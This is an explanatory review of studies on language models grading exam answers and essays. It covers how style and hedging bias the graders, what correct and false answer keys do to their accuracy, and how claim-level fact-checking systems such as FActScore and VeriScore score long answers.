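Adding confident phrases to wrong answers didn't noticeably help with any of the five graders, and it hurt with Llama-3-8B. Expressing doubt had a larger effect. GPT-4o accepted 93% of correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 74% when they were hedged, even though it had the right answer for comparison. A plain statement already sounds certain, so a student who states a wrong answer plainly may do better than one who gives the right answer but admits some doubt.

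The graders were also less accurate when they had to choose between a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% with plain wording to 90%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 77% to 63%. Hedging could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 59% of the time, but only 23% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

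These graders only had to decide whether the answer matched the reference, so a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" was irrelevant. In an exam, penalising the hedge may be fair, because it can be evidence that a student is guessing.

Those models are now old. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 600 research ideas taken from papers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea several times. In some versions it changed only the style, for example by making the claims more confident. In others it removed supporting detail or introduced a logical flaw, and used grand or confident language to hide the change. People who checked a sample found that more than 90% of the style-only rewrites kept the idea's substance.

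The table shows how often each grader scored a strong idea written plainly above a weak idea written persuasively. Ties counted as failures.

| Grader | Strong idea scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63 |
| OpenReviewer | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 |

The range is very wide, and the smaller Qwen model did much better than the larger one. In some of the failures, the grader may have given both ideas the same score rather than preferring the weak one. Still, a school can't assume that a larger model will be less influenced by style.

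The missing detail and faulty logic were in the text itself, so spotting them did not depend mainly on outside facts. Abstracts of related papers didn't help the four general-purpose models, which on average scored the strong idea higher 58% of the time without the abstracts and 55% or 53% with them, depending on how Ji and colleagues chose the papers. This is further evidence that difficulty checking facts explains only part of the problem.

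### Two studies of student essays

Planted faults show what a grader can get wrong, but real essays mix strengths and weaknesses. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham had already marked as part of students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again in March 2026.

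The researchers used 153 assignments to choose prompts and the other 608 to test the models. They also measured 33 features of each text, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and language errors. The models' combined marks correlated reliably with 20 of these features, while the human marks correlated reliably with only 5. The University of Cambridge's May 2026 summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, describes the models as "oversensitive to linguistic features".

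The later paper gives a more qualified picture, though nobody checked its essays for false claims. The models' marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. Combining three models also averages out some random variation, so correlations are easier to detect than in a single human mark. Students who understand more psychology may also write in a richer vocabulary, so a grader that rewarded only understanding would show some of the same correlations.

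Corsi and colleagues tested each model with no rubric, with short grade descriptions and with the university's full rubric. The full rubric didn't bring any model's marks closer to the human ones, and it moved Gemini 3 Flash's marks about 1.3 points further away on average. Better instructions about content may therefore help less than a teacher would expect.

The models made their largest errors by avoiding the ends of the scale. They overmarked essays that humans had marked below 50 by an average of 11.6 points out of 100, and undermarked essays that humans had marked 70 or more by 11.9. This suggests a sixth explanation for high marks on bad work, which is that the grader rarely gives low marks, whatever the style.

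But part of that gap is a statistical effect. Some essays with a mark of 48 are better essays that were marked harshly, so almost any second marker would give them more. Sunkavalli allowed for this by taking school essays with two human marks, sorting them by one mark and comparing the models' marks with the other. The models still avoided extreme marks on two of the four essay sets. They showed no such pattern on the third set, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

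In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) at the University of Alberta found a different relationship between form and marks. They had six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, mark 5,269 essays by school pupils and by university students learning English. On the school essays, the kappa between two human raters was 0.72, while no model's kappa with either rater was higher than about 0.30.

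In the essays where model and human scores differed most, Mathew and colleagues found that the models overrated short, undeveloped essays, often with the comment that the writer had at least addressed the question. The models also took marks off long, well-developed essays for small spelling and grammar errors that the human raters had tolerated. An automatic checker found at least one language error in every essay with the highest human score.

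The models also gave higher scores to essays they praised more and lower scores to those they criticized more. To see which comments mattered most, the researchers trained a second program to predict each model's score from the number of positive and negative comments on each trait. On one set of school essays, the strongest predictor for GPT-4.1 was praise for ideas. For GPT-3.5 it was criticism of spelling, grammar and other conventions, and for GPT-5 mini, criticism of style and praise for ideas were roughly tied.

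Form mattered mainly because essays lost marks for visible language errors, even when people thought the essays excellent. The results don't suggest that graders simply rewarded impressive-looking essays, because then they should have underrated the short ones, and GPT-4.1's scores should have depended less on ideas. A false essay may therefore do well because it answers the question and has no obvious faults.

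Comments that match the score don't prevent this, because a grader that misses a false thesis can praise the idea and give it a high score. The study didn't check whether the praise was accurate.

### Human markers also reward fluency

People have some of the same habits. All the groups in Wu and Aji's experiment tended to choose longer answers, though the experts did so least. In the Alberta study, human scores rose steeply with length, while the essays' readability hardly changed. Longer essays usually have room for more argument, so some of that reward is probably fair. Human marks for the psychology essays were also related to sophisticated vocabulary, readability and language errors, though fewer features mattered than in the models' marks.

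Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of university marking in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks at Cambridge, which is within that range, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan.

People and models differed most clearly in how they treated expressions of doubt. The researchers who added hedges to trivia answers also asked people to judge a sample of 100. People correctly judged 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of the confident ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones. Like the models, they had a reference answer. Without one, people may be much easier to impress. Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely distinguished correct answers from those with major errors, even when asked only about accuracy.

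## Can a grader catch errors in what it does not know, and does an answer key help?

Graders miss many more errors when they can't answer the question themselves. If the question has one right answer, a correct key makes up for most of the missing knowledge, and it can make a weak model a better grader than a strong one without a key. But a key with a mistake can be worse than no key, and even a correct key can lead a grader to reject good answers that the key doesn't list. On open-ended work, such as essays and summaries, keys have helped much less.

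### Questions the grader gets wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had the same models answer questions and grade the answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked solution. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people judged each of the 1,200 answers. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the people reached no clear verdict.

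In one question, the student must find the expense for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease, with $3,000 paid up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. Telephones are cheap enough to qualify for a simplified accounting rule that spreads the total evenly over the lease, so the expense is $21,000 / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875. A grader unfamiliar with the rule has little basis for rejecting an answer that records only the $3,000 already paid.

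Five of the models then graded the answers, with and without the human-written solutions. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the people (kappa) when it marked one answer at a time. It separates the questions the grader had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Grader | Answered correctly, no key | Answered correctly, key | Got wrong, no key | Got wrong, key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
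| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without an answer key, no grader did much better than chance on the questions it had itself answered wrong. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with people more closely when it had a key than GPT-4o did without one.

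Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, which may explain some of the low agreement. But the answers and the human verdicts were the same with and without the key, so most of the shortfall seems to come from lacking the knowledge that the key supplied. Kappa depends partly on how many of the answers are right, which can differ between the two groups of questions, so GPT-4o's 0.81 doesn't mean that it graded better when it didn't know the answer.

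GPT-4o still graded worse on questions it couldn't answer when it compared a right answer with a wrong one. Its kappa on these pairs was 0.78 for questions it could answer and 0.30 for those it couldn't. When it used its own answer as the key, the 0.30 fell to 0.16 because the key then contained its own mistake.

These graders all date from 2024, and newer models can answer more questions, but a strong model still needs a key for some of them. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) tested graders on numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. With the key, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 99.4% of 4,530 answers, with a miss rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Qwen3-14B was right on 88.4% and Qwen3-8B on 85.0%. According to the study, removing the key hurt grading far more than switching between models did.

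Graders without an answer key often score too generously. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some set-ups, and people who checked a sample generally agreed with the changes. When 12 graders scored answers one at a time for *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), their scores bunched near the top of the scale, because most answers look good in isolation.

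### Right and false solutions in physics

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University shows how much an answer key can help newer models, and how much a bad key can hurt. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 marked answers to 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. Three people marked the same answers, and the study used their majority verdict as the standard.

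Each model graded the answers first without a solution, then with the correct solution, then with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions through simple changes, such as multiplying the result by ten, doubling it, flipping its sign or choosing a different multiple-choice option.

The researchers measured the average error as a fraction of the marks available:

error = (1/*n*) Σ |*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ| / *m*ᵢ

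Here *g*ᵢ is the grader's mark for answer *i*, *h*ᵢ is the human mark and *m*ᵢ is the maximum mark. An error of 0.1 means the grader was off by 10% of the available marks on average. The panel's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

| Grader | Blind | Right solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
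| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Panel | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Giving the panel the right solution reduced its error by about a third, and giving it a false one made the error two and a half times as large. Individual people were off by 0.051, though this comparison favours them because each person's mark counted towards the majority they were compared with.

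False solutions did the most harm to the grades of fully correct answers. On the 652 answers that people had marked as fully correct, graders given a false solution took off an average of 29% to 60% of the marks, depending on the model. On each of five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

The rank order changed less. The panel's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.85 blind, 0.89 with the right solution and 0.77 with the false one. This is probably because a false solution lowers the marks of many right answers but rarely raises the mark of a wrong one.

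Yeadon and colleagues also looked for answers on which all five models disagreed completely with the human markers. Without the correct solution, the models unanimously gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none. One of these answers put the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool at about 4.2 million newtons because it counted only the water. The correct figure, which includes air pressure, is about 28 million. When given the correct solution, the models made only two such errors.

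The opposite error became slightly more common. The number of fully correct answers that all five models marked as zero rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The solution was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected the more precise answer of 9.361. The increase could be chance, but giving graders a solution plausibly makes them stricter about answers that look different from it.

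GPT-3.5 wrote every answer in this experiment, and its mistakes may not resemble a student's. Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how well the graders would do in practice. The graders also marked answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 771 harder questions from Durham's own exams, for which no solutions were available. The grading errors were larger (0.202 to 0.250), but the rank correlations with the question setters' marks were still fairly strong (0.61 to 0.69).

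**Essays** gave a very different result. The models marked 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Their blind marks averaged about 14 points out of 100 below the human marks, so graders without a key aren't always generous. The panel's rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.09, and −0.04 when the models also had the human markers' guidance, which listed course content and possible ideas. Adding marked example scripts moved the marks into the usual range and reduced the panel's average error from about 13 points to 3, but it didn't improve the ranking, as the correlation was still only 0.03.

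However, the human markers hardly agreed with each other either. The average rank correlation between two of them was 0.05, and the reliability of a single marker, *r*, was only 0.035 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging *k* markers raises the reliability to

*r*ₖ = *k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

which is about 0.15 for five markers. Even a perfect grader could expect a correlation of only about √0.15, or 0.39, with their average mark. The experiment therefore says little about whether the models could rank essays when people agree on what a good one looks like. Models agreed with human markers much better on the psychology assignments described earlier.

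An answer key isn't always necessary. Three of the models marked 1,400 scientific plots on a general 0–5 quality scale without a reference solution, and their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.84 to 0.91. A grader can see some features of a sensible plot, such as labelled axes and correct units. The models also saw the notebook that led up to each plot.

### Following a false key or ignoring it

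The Durham graders deferred to false solutions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite in *Judging Against the Reference*, where graders ignored a reference that conflicted with their own knowledge.

The researchers started with questions that had short factual answers and replaced the answer in the key. If the answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap might replace him with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, while a plausible swap might use another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. Each grader was then given two submissions, one naming Buffon and one naming the replacement, and was supposed to accept the one that matched the key, even if it was false. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the 13 graders on SciQ, a set of science questions. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of matching submissions accepted and the share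 of clashing ones rejected.

| Grader | Original key | Random swap | Original key | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

The graders could follow an altered key, but they lost accuracy when it contradicted what they believed. When the researchers put a grader's own mistaken belief into the key, the loss nearly disappeared.

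The two studies conflict less than they seem, because they mostly tested different pairings of answer and key. The Durham graders rejected many right answers for clashing with a false solution. Lee and colleagues count that kind of rejection as correct, since it follows the key. The graders in Lee's study failed most often on false submissions that matched a false key. Probably few of the Durham answers matched the false solution, because GPT-3.5 would rarely have made the exact error that DeepSeek introduced.

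A grader that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the key and the grader's own knowledge would reject both submissions under a swapped key. It would score 50%, about the same as GPT-4o, and would appear to follow the key in Durham's test and override it in the other. This behavior can't fully explain Llama's 36.2%, which is only possible if Llama accepted at least 28% of the true answers that contradicted the key.

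The choice of model probably explains some of the remaining difference. GPT-5 nearly always followed swapped keys, while its successor, GPT-5.2, had one of the largest errors with Durham's false solutions. Turning on reasoning also made Qwen-3-30B follow the key much more faithfully. But the two studies had no models in common, and Lee and colleagues found that larger models didn't reliably follow the key better.

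For short factual answers, random swaps generally did more damage than plausible ones. Nobody has tested this on the physics questions. A result ten times too large still looks like an answer, so a grader may be less likely to reject it than a name unrelated to the question.

The kind of answer may also matter, but neither study compared names with calculated numbers. A grader may recall a well-known scientific fact but has to calculate the force on a particular swimming pool, so it may be less sure of the calculated answer. This idea fits Lee and colleagues' finding that graders resisted more when the swapped-in name was famous, since they had probably learned more that contradicted it.

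Instructions are harder to rule out. Yeadon and colleagues told the graders to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, but didn't test milder instructions with false solutions. Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but none solved the problem. They didn't try Yeadon's wording.

Which behaviour is better depends on whether the key is right. If an examiner updates the key after a change in the law, the grader should follow it even if the model was trained on the old law, but the grader should object if a typing error in the key conflicts with a student's correct answer. It would be safest for the grader to report the conflict and let a person decide.

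Krumdick and colleagues gave their five graders references that people had edited to make the final answer wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question. A nearly right reference was therefore much worse than an obviously irrelevant one. In a few cases, though, a grader identified the mistake and overruled the reference.

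### Records with gaps

A reference can also mislead by leaving something out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel studied this with RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. New RFCs often replace old ones, and the publisher records which replaced which. The researchers asked which RFC specified a given standard on a given date, then had graders check an answer that cited one.

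A grader could catch every outdated citation by objecting to anything old, so the researchers matched each of 48 outdated citations with three correct ones to detect such shortcuts.

| Answer | Document cited | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated citation | The replaced RFC | After the replacement | Flag |
| Control | The RFC that replaced it | After the replacement | Pass |
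| Date control | The replaced RFC | Before the replacement | Pass |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | After the update | Pass |

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The controls showed that it was flagging old documents regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5.

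In the main experiment, the graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. Some prompts also included a line from the record. When the record was complete, all four graders caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. An ordinary program that looked up each document in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 citations to those documents each grader caught. The last three columns show the results when the researchers presented the same incomplete record in other ways.

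| Grader | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the record than without it, even though the graders still had both texts. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. Even with the true statement "no replacement recorded", graders caught far fewer errors than they did with the texts alone.

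Trusting the record was reasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. The graders may also have noticed the conflict but had no way to report it. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report it, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the option for 14 of the 24 citations, and none of the other graders used it for more than three.

With the warning, three of the graders again caught most of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of the 48 decoys when they had the incomplete record and no warning. With the warning they flagged 8 and 6, the same numbers as from the texts alone, although the record was right about every decoy. The warning seems to have made them stop using the record, when they would have done better to weigh it against the texts.

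RFCs may make this task easier than other documents would, because a replacement usually keeps the old title. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 outdated citations from the texts alone, and Gemma caught 2. Contracts could be harder, because an amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. The test also used few documents, so the differences between graders are uncertain.

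### What an answer key should contain

An answer key has to be correct, and published keys often aren't. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A person doesn't have to write every key, though. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, using its solutions as keys after people had verified them gave an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written solutions.

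Even a correct key is usually incomplete, and graders tend to mark down correct answers that it omits. In a test of answers about statute law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader given the official answers with human raters. The raters accepted 72% of the submissions. The grader wrongly rejected 15% of those (the false-alarm rate) and accepted 3% of the ones the raters rejected (the miss rate). Some of the answers the grader rejected were consistent with the official one but less specific.

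Because these errors are mostly wrong rejections, a person could check only the rejected work. They would read 379 of the 1,000 submissions, and the 9 wrong acceptances would be the only errors left. This approach depends on the grader accepting few wrong answers, so it would suit Claude Opus 5.5 on the solar-cell questions better than Qwen3-8B, which accepted 17% of the wrong answers even with the key.

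A fuller key should prevent some of the wrong rejections. Yeadon and colleagues' prompt already told graders to credit alternative methods that were clearly correct, so a general instruction of that kind isn't enough. For a question with a definite answer, the errors above suggest that the key should include:

- the acceptable range and units, so that 9.361 yards counts as well as 9.4
- the steps that earn marks, and whether a result close to the right one earns any if the method is wrong
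- other acceptable methods and wordings, and how much detail an answer needs
- common wrong answers and the marks they deserve
- the date or edition for which the answer holds, and any known gaps

A range of accepted numerical answers can't replace marks for method. One Durham question asked for the force on a cork, which was 5,760 newtons. All five models gave full marks to an answer of about 5,882, even with the solution in the prompt. That answer came from calculating the force on the base of the jug instead of on the cork, but it was only 2% too high, so a generous range would have accepted it.

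An answer key needs to accept a wider range of answers for an estimate than for a measurement. The Durham models gave zero to a reasonable estimate of how many books a library could hold because it differed from the textbook's 600,000. The examiner has to decide in advance how far an estimate can be from the textbook's figure and still earn credit.

For open-ended work, a reference answer is one of many good answers, and it can make grading worse if the grader treats it as the only one. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had graders look for errors in news summaries. Showing the graders the original article made the errors they reported more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The graders may have marked true details as errors because the reference summary left them out. On questions with a single answer, a reference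 answer helped.

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hosho, also found that stating the task's requirements reduced unfounded complaints more than any other information they tried. When a grader already has the source and the instructions, a reference answer may add little. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded translations with and without a reference translation, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings changed by less than 0.07.

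An essay key should therefore list the claims and arguments expected in an answer, identify which are optional, and allow the same marks for other sound arguments. A sample essay can illustrate the standard, but the prompt should label it as an example. Durham's marking guidance didn't improve the ranking of essays, though it's hard to tell whether this was because of the guidance or the inconsistent human marks.

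Before using a key, an examiner can test the grader on answers whose marks are obvious. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, does this with three controls for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The reference solution should get close to full marks and the other two very few. If the solution to another case scores well, the grader is probably rewarding legal style. These controls don't show how the grader treats valid answers that differ from the key, so the examiner should add a few of those.

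The grader also needs a way to handle answers that the key doesn't cover. Besides "right" and "wrong", it could mark an answer "not in the key" and send it to a person. If the person accepts the answer, the examiner should add it to the key and have the grader re-mark earlier submissions that gave it. Otherwise, students graded earlier would lose marks for an answer that was later accepted.

Some graders may rarely use that option, since most rarely reported conflicts with the RFC record. Another check would be to grade each submission twice, first without the key and then with it. A person could then read any answer that gets full marks without the key and zero with it, because either the first grading missed an error or the key is wrong or incomplete. None of these studies tested this check, and it would miss valid answers that the grader rejects both times.

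## What does checking each claim against sources add?

An essay rarely has a complete answer key, but a grader can search for evidence about each of its claims. Access to sources stops a grader from accepting many false claims that it would accept from memory, but doesn't make it reliable. In a 2026 comparison on long answers, the best system had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Because the grader judges claims one at a time, it can also give a high mark to an essay whose central claim is false.

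### FActScore and SAFE

A text is rarely all true or all false. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined biographies that ChatGPT had written, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They therefore scored each biography by the share of its claims that a chosen source, Wikipedia, supports:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of claims, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the source supports claim *i* and 0 if it doesn't. People first checked the claims by hand, at about $4 per biography, and ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

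Min and colleagues then had ChatGPT do the checking. Working from memory, it accepted 90% of the claims in biographies it had written itself. When given passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 65%, much closer to the human figure. For biographies by an older model, InstructGPT, it accepted 82% of claims from memory and 48% with the passages, while people accepted about 42%. The passages made little difference for biographies by Perplexity, which searches the web before it writes, because ChatGPT's figure from memory was already within four points of the human one.

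*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia and so can check texts on many more subjects. Most later systems follow the same steps.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose an exam asks what Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for, and a student writes:

> Albert Einstein, the greatest mind of his century, was born in Ulm in 1879. He failed mathematics at school. He nevertheless won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity. He gave his Nobel lecture in Gothenburg in 1923. He moved to the United States in 1933 and died in Princeton in 1955.

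An LLM first splits the paragraph into single claims. The last sentence becomes two, one about the move and one about the death.

It then drops any claim that nobody could check, in this case "the greatest mind of his century". VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, keeps only claims about an event or state that reliable outside sources could confirm. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) explain in *VeriFastScore* that this excludes opinions, personal experiences, hypotheticals and advice.

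Next, the LLM rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "He" with "Albert Einstein". *TriQua* (2026) checks that the rewritten claim keeps its original meaning and that a reader could understand it without the rest of the text. If the LLM can't tell whom "he" refers to, it should stop, and the instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allow it to.

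The system then searches for each claim, and an LLM compares the claim with the results and labels it. Suppose the searches turn out like this:

| Claim about Einstein | True? | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was born in Ulm in 1879 | Yes | An encyclopedia that agrees | Supported |
| Failed mathematics at school | No | A trivia website that repeats the legend | Supported |
| Won the 1921 prize for relativity | No | The Nobel Prize website, which credits his work on the photoelectric effect | Contradicted |
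| Gave his Nobel lecture in Gothenburg in 1923 | Yes | Short biographies that don't mention the lecture | Not found |
| Moved to the United States in 1933 | Yes | An encyclopedia that agrees | Supported |
| Died in Princeton in 1955 | Yes | An encyclopedia that agrees | Supported |

Finally, a program turns the labels into a mark. Four of the six claims have support, so the score is 67%. Four of the six are also true, but the two counts match only by luck, because the student wrongly gains credit for the legend and wrongly loses it for the lecture.

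FActScore counts a claim as unsupported if no support for it is found, which is harsh on a student who knows something obscure. Searching again or asking the student for a source would be fairer.

### When the central claim is false

The student got the question wrong and still scored 67%. Adding 14 more correct details from the encyclopedia would raise the score to 18 out of 20, or 90%.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write answers and then falsify the most important fact in each one, for example by making Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 83% to 77%.

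They then had GPT-4o label the claims that were vital to answering the question, true or not. Counting only those claims lowered the score from 73% to 49%. A stricter rule, which flagged an answer if any vital claim lacked support, caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those flags may have been right, since GPT-4o also wrote the originals and could have made errors. The rule worked less well on open-ended requests such as "tell me about George Washington", where it isn't clear which fact matters most. It flagged 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals.

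Another option is to count every claim but give each one a weight *w*ᵢ:

weighted score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The table applies several rules to the Einstein paragraph and to the longer version with 14 extra details.

| Rule | 6 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims count equally | 67% | 90% |
| The central claim counts ten times as much as any other | 27% | 62% |
| The central claim is worth half the mark | 40% | 47% |
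| Only the central claim counts | 0% | 0% |

Even a weight of ten loses much of its effect when the student adds enough correct details. Reserving a fixed share of the mark for the central claim works better, because padding can't reduce that share.

Someone still has to choose each fact's weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) bases the weights on how many strong models mention a fact in their own answers, but a fact that many models mention may not be what the exam asks about. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. An examiner who knows the question can set the weights before marking begins.

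### Accuracy and cost

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on one set of long answers from language models and two sets of scientific texts. Each system had to decide whether sources supported each sentence. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini. Balanced accuracy is averaged over the three sets and covers only the sentences on which a system reached a verdict. Costs are per answer on the first set, where answers averaged 465 words.

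| System | Balanced accuracy (%) | Sentences with a verdict (%) | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 53.5 | 96.4 | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 64.5 | 73.5 | 45 | 34 |
| FastFact | 59.1 | 44.1 | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 64.8 | 80.9 | 26 | 21 |

Wang and colleagues' ElementCheck keeps sentences whole and checks their parts separately only when a sentence links many things. It outperforms VeriScore mostly because it reaches a verdict on more sentences. On the sentences that both systems covered, they were about equally good at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones. ElementCheck's best balanced accuracy was 70.4%, with the open model Qwen3-235B.

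A newer model can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. On the long answers, ElementCheck with GPT-4o mini missed 44% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of the supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it missed 20% but wrongly flagged 33%. A teacher using the GPT-5.1 version would have to dismiss many false alarms.

Follow-up searches caught more unsupported sentences than retrieving more text from a single search. In a simplified version of the system, GPT-4o mini missed 84% of the unsupported sentences after one search. Doubling the number of search results raised that to 89%, and using passages from the full web pages raised it to 91%, perhaps because the extra text contained more irrelevant material. When the system instead wrote a new query about whatever was still unclear, the miss rate fell to 48%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 11%.

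Checking each claim against sources is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore typically finds 23 claims in a 14-sentence answer. It makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more calls to check them, which takes about 100 seconds in total. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract and check all the claims in one pass, which made the whole process 6.6 times faster.

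The faster system's overall scores correlated well with VeriScore's, at 0.80. But the system gave only 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label, gave 18% a different one, and left out 15%. It may therefore be good enough for comparing chatbots, but it is riskier for telling a student which sentence is wrong.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) cuts the cost of checking against long sources in a different way. It checks peer reviews of research papers. An LLM first lists what each review comment assumes about the paper, without reading the paper. A cheaper model then compares those assumptions with the paper.

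### Does splitting the text help?

Splitting a long answer into separate claims can expose a small error that a grader would otherwise overlook. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) found that claim-level scores were more sensitive than whole-answer scores to planted errors such as wrong years and places.

Models may also handle facts better one at a time. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models factual questions singly and in groups of five. Nearly all the models did better on single questions. In the groups, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. However, the experiment tested how well models answer questions, and checking claims may be different.

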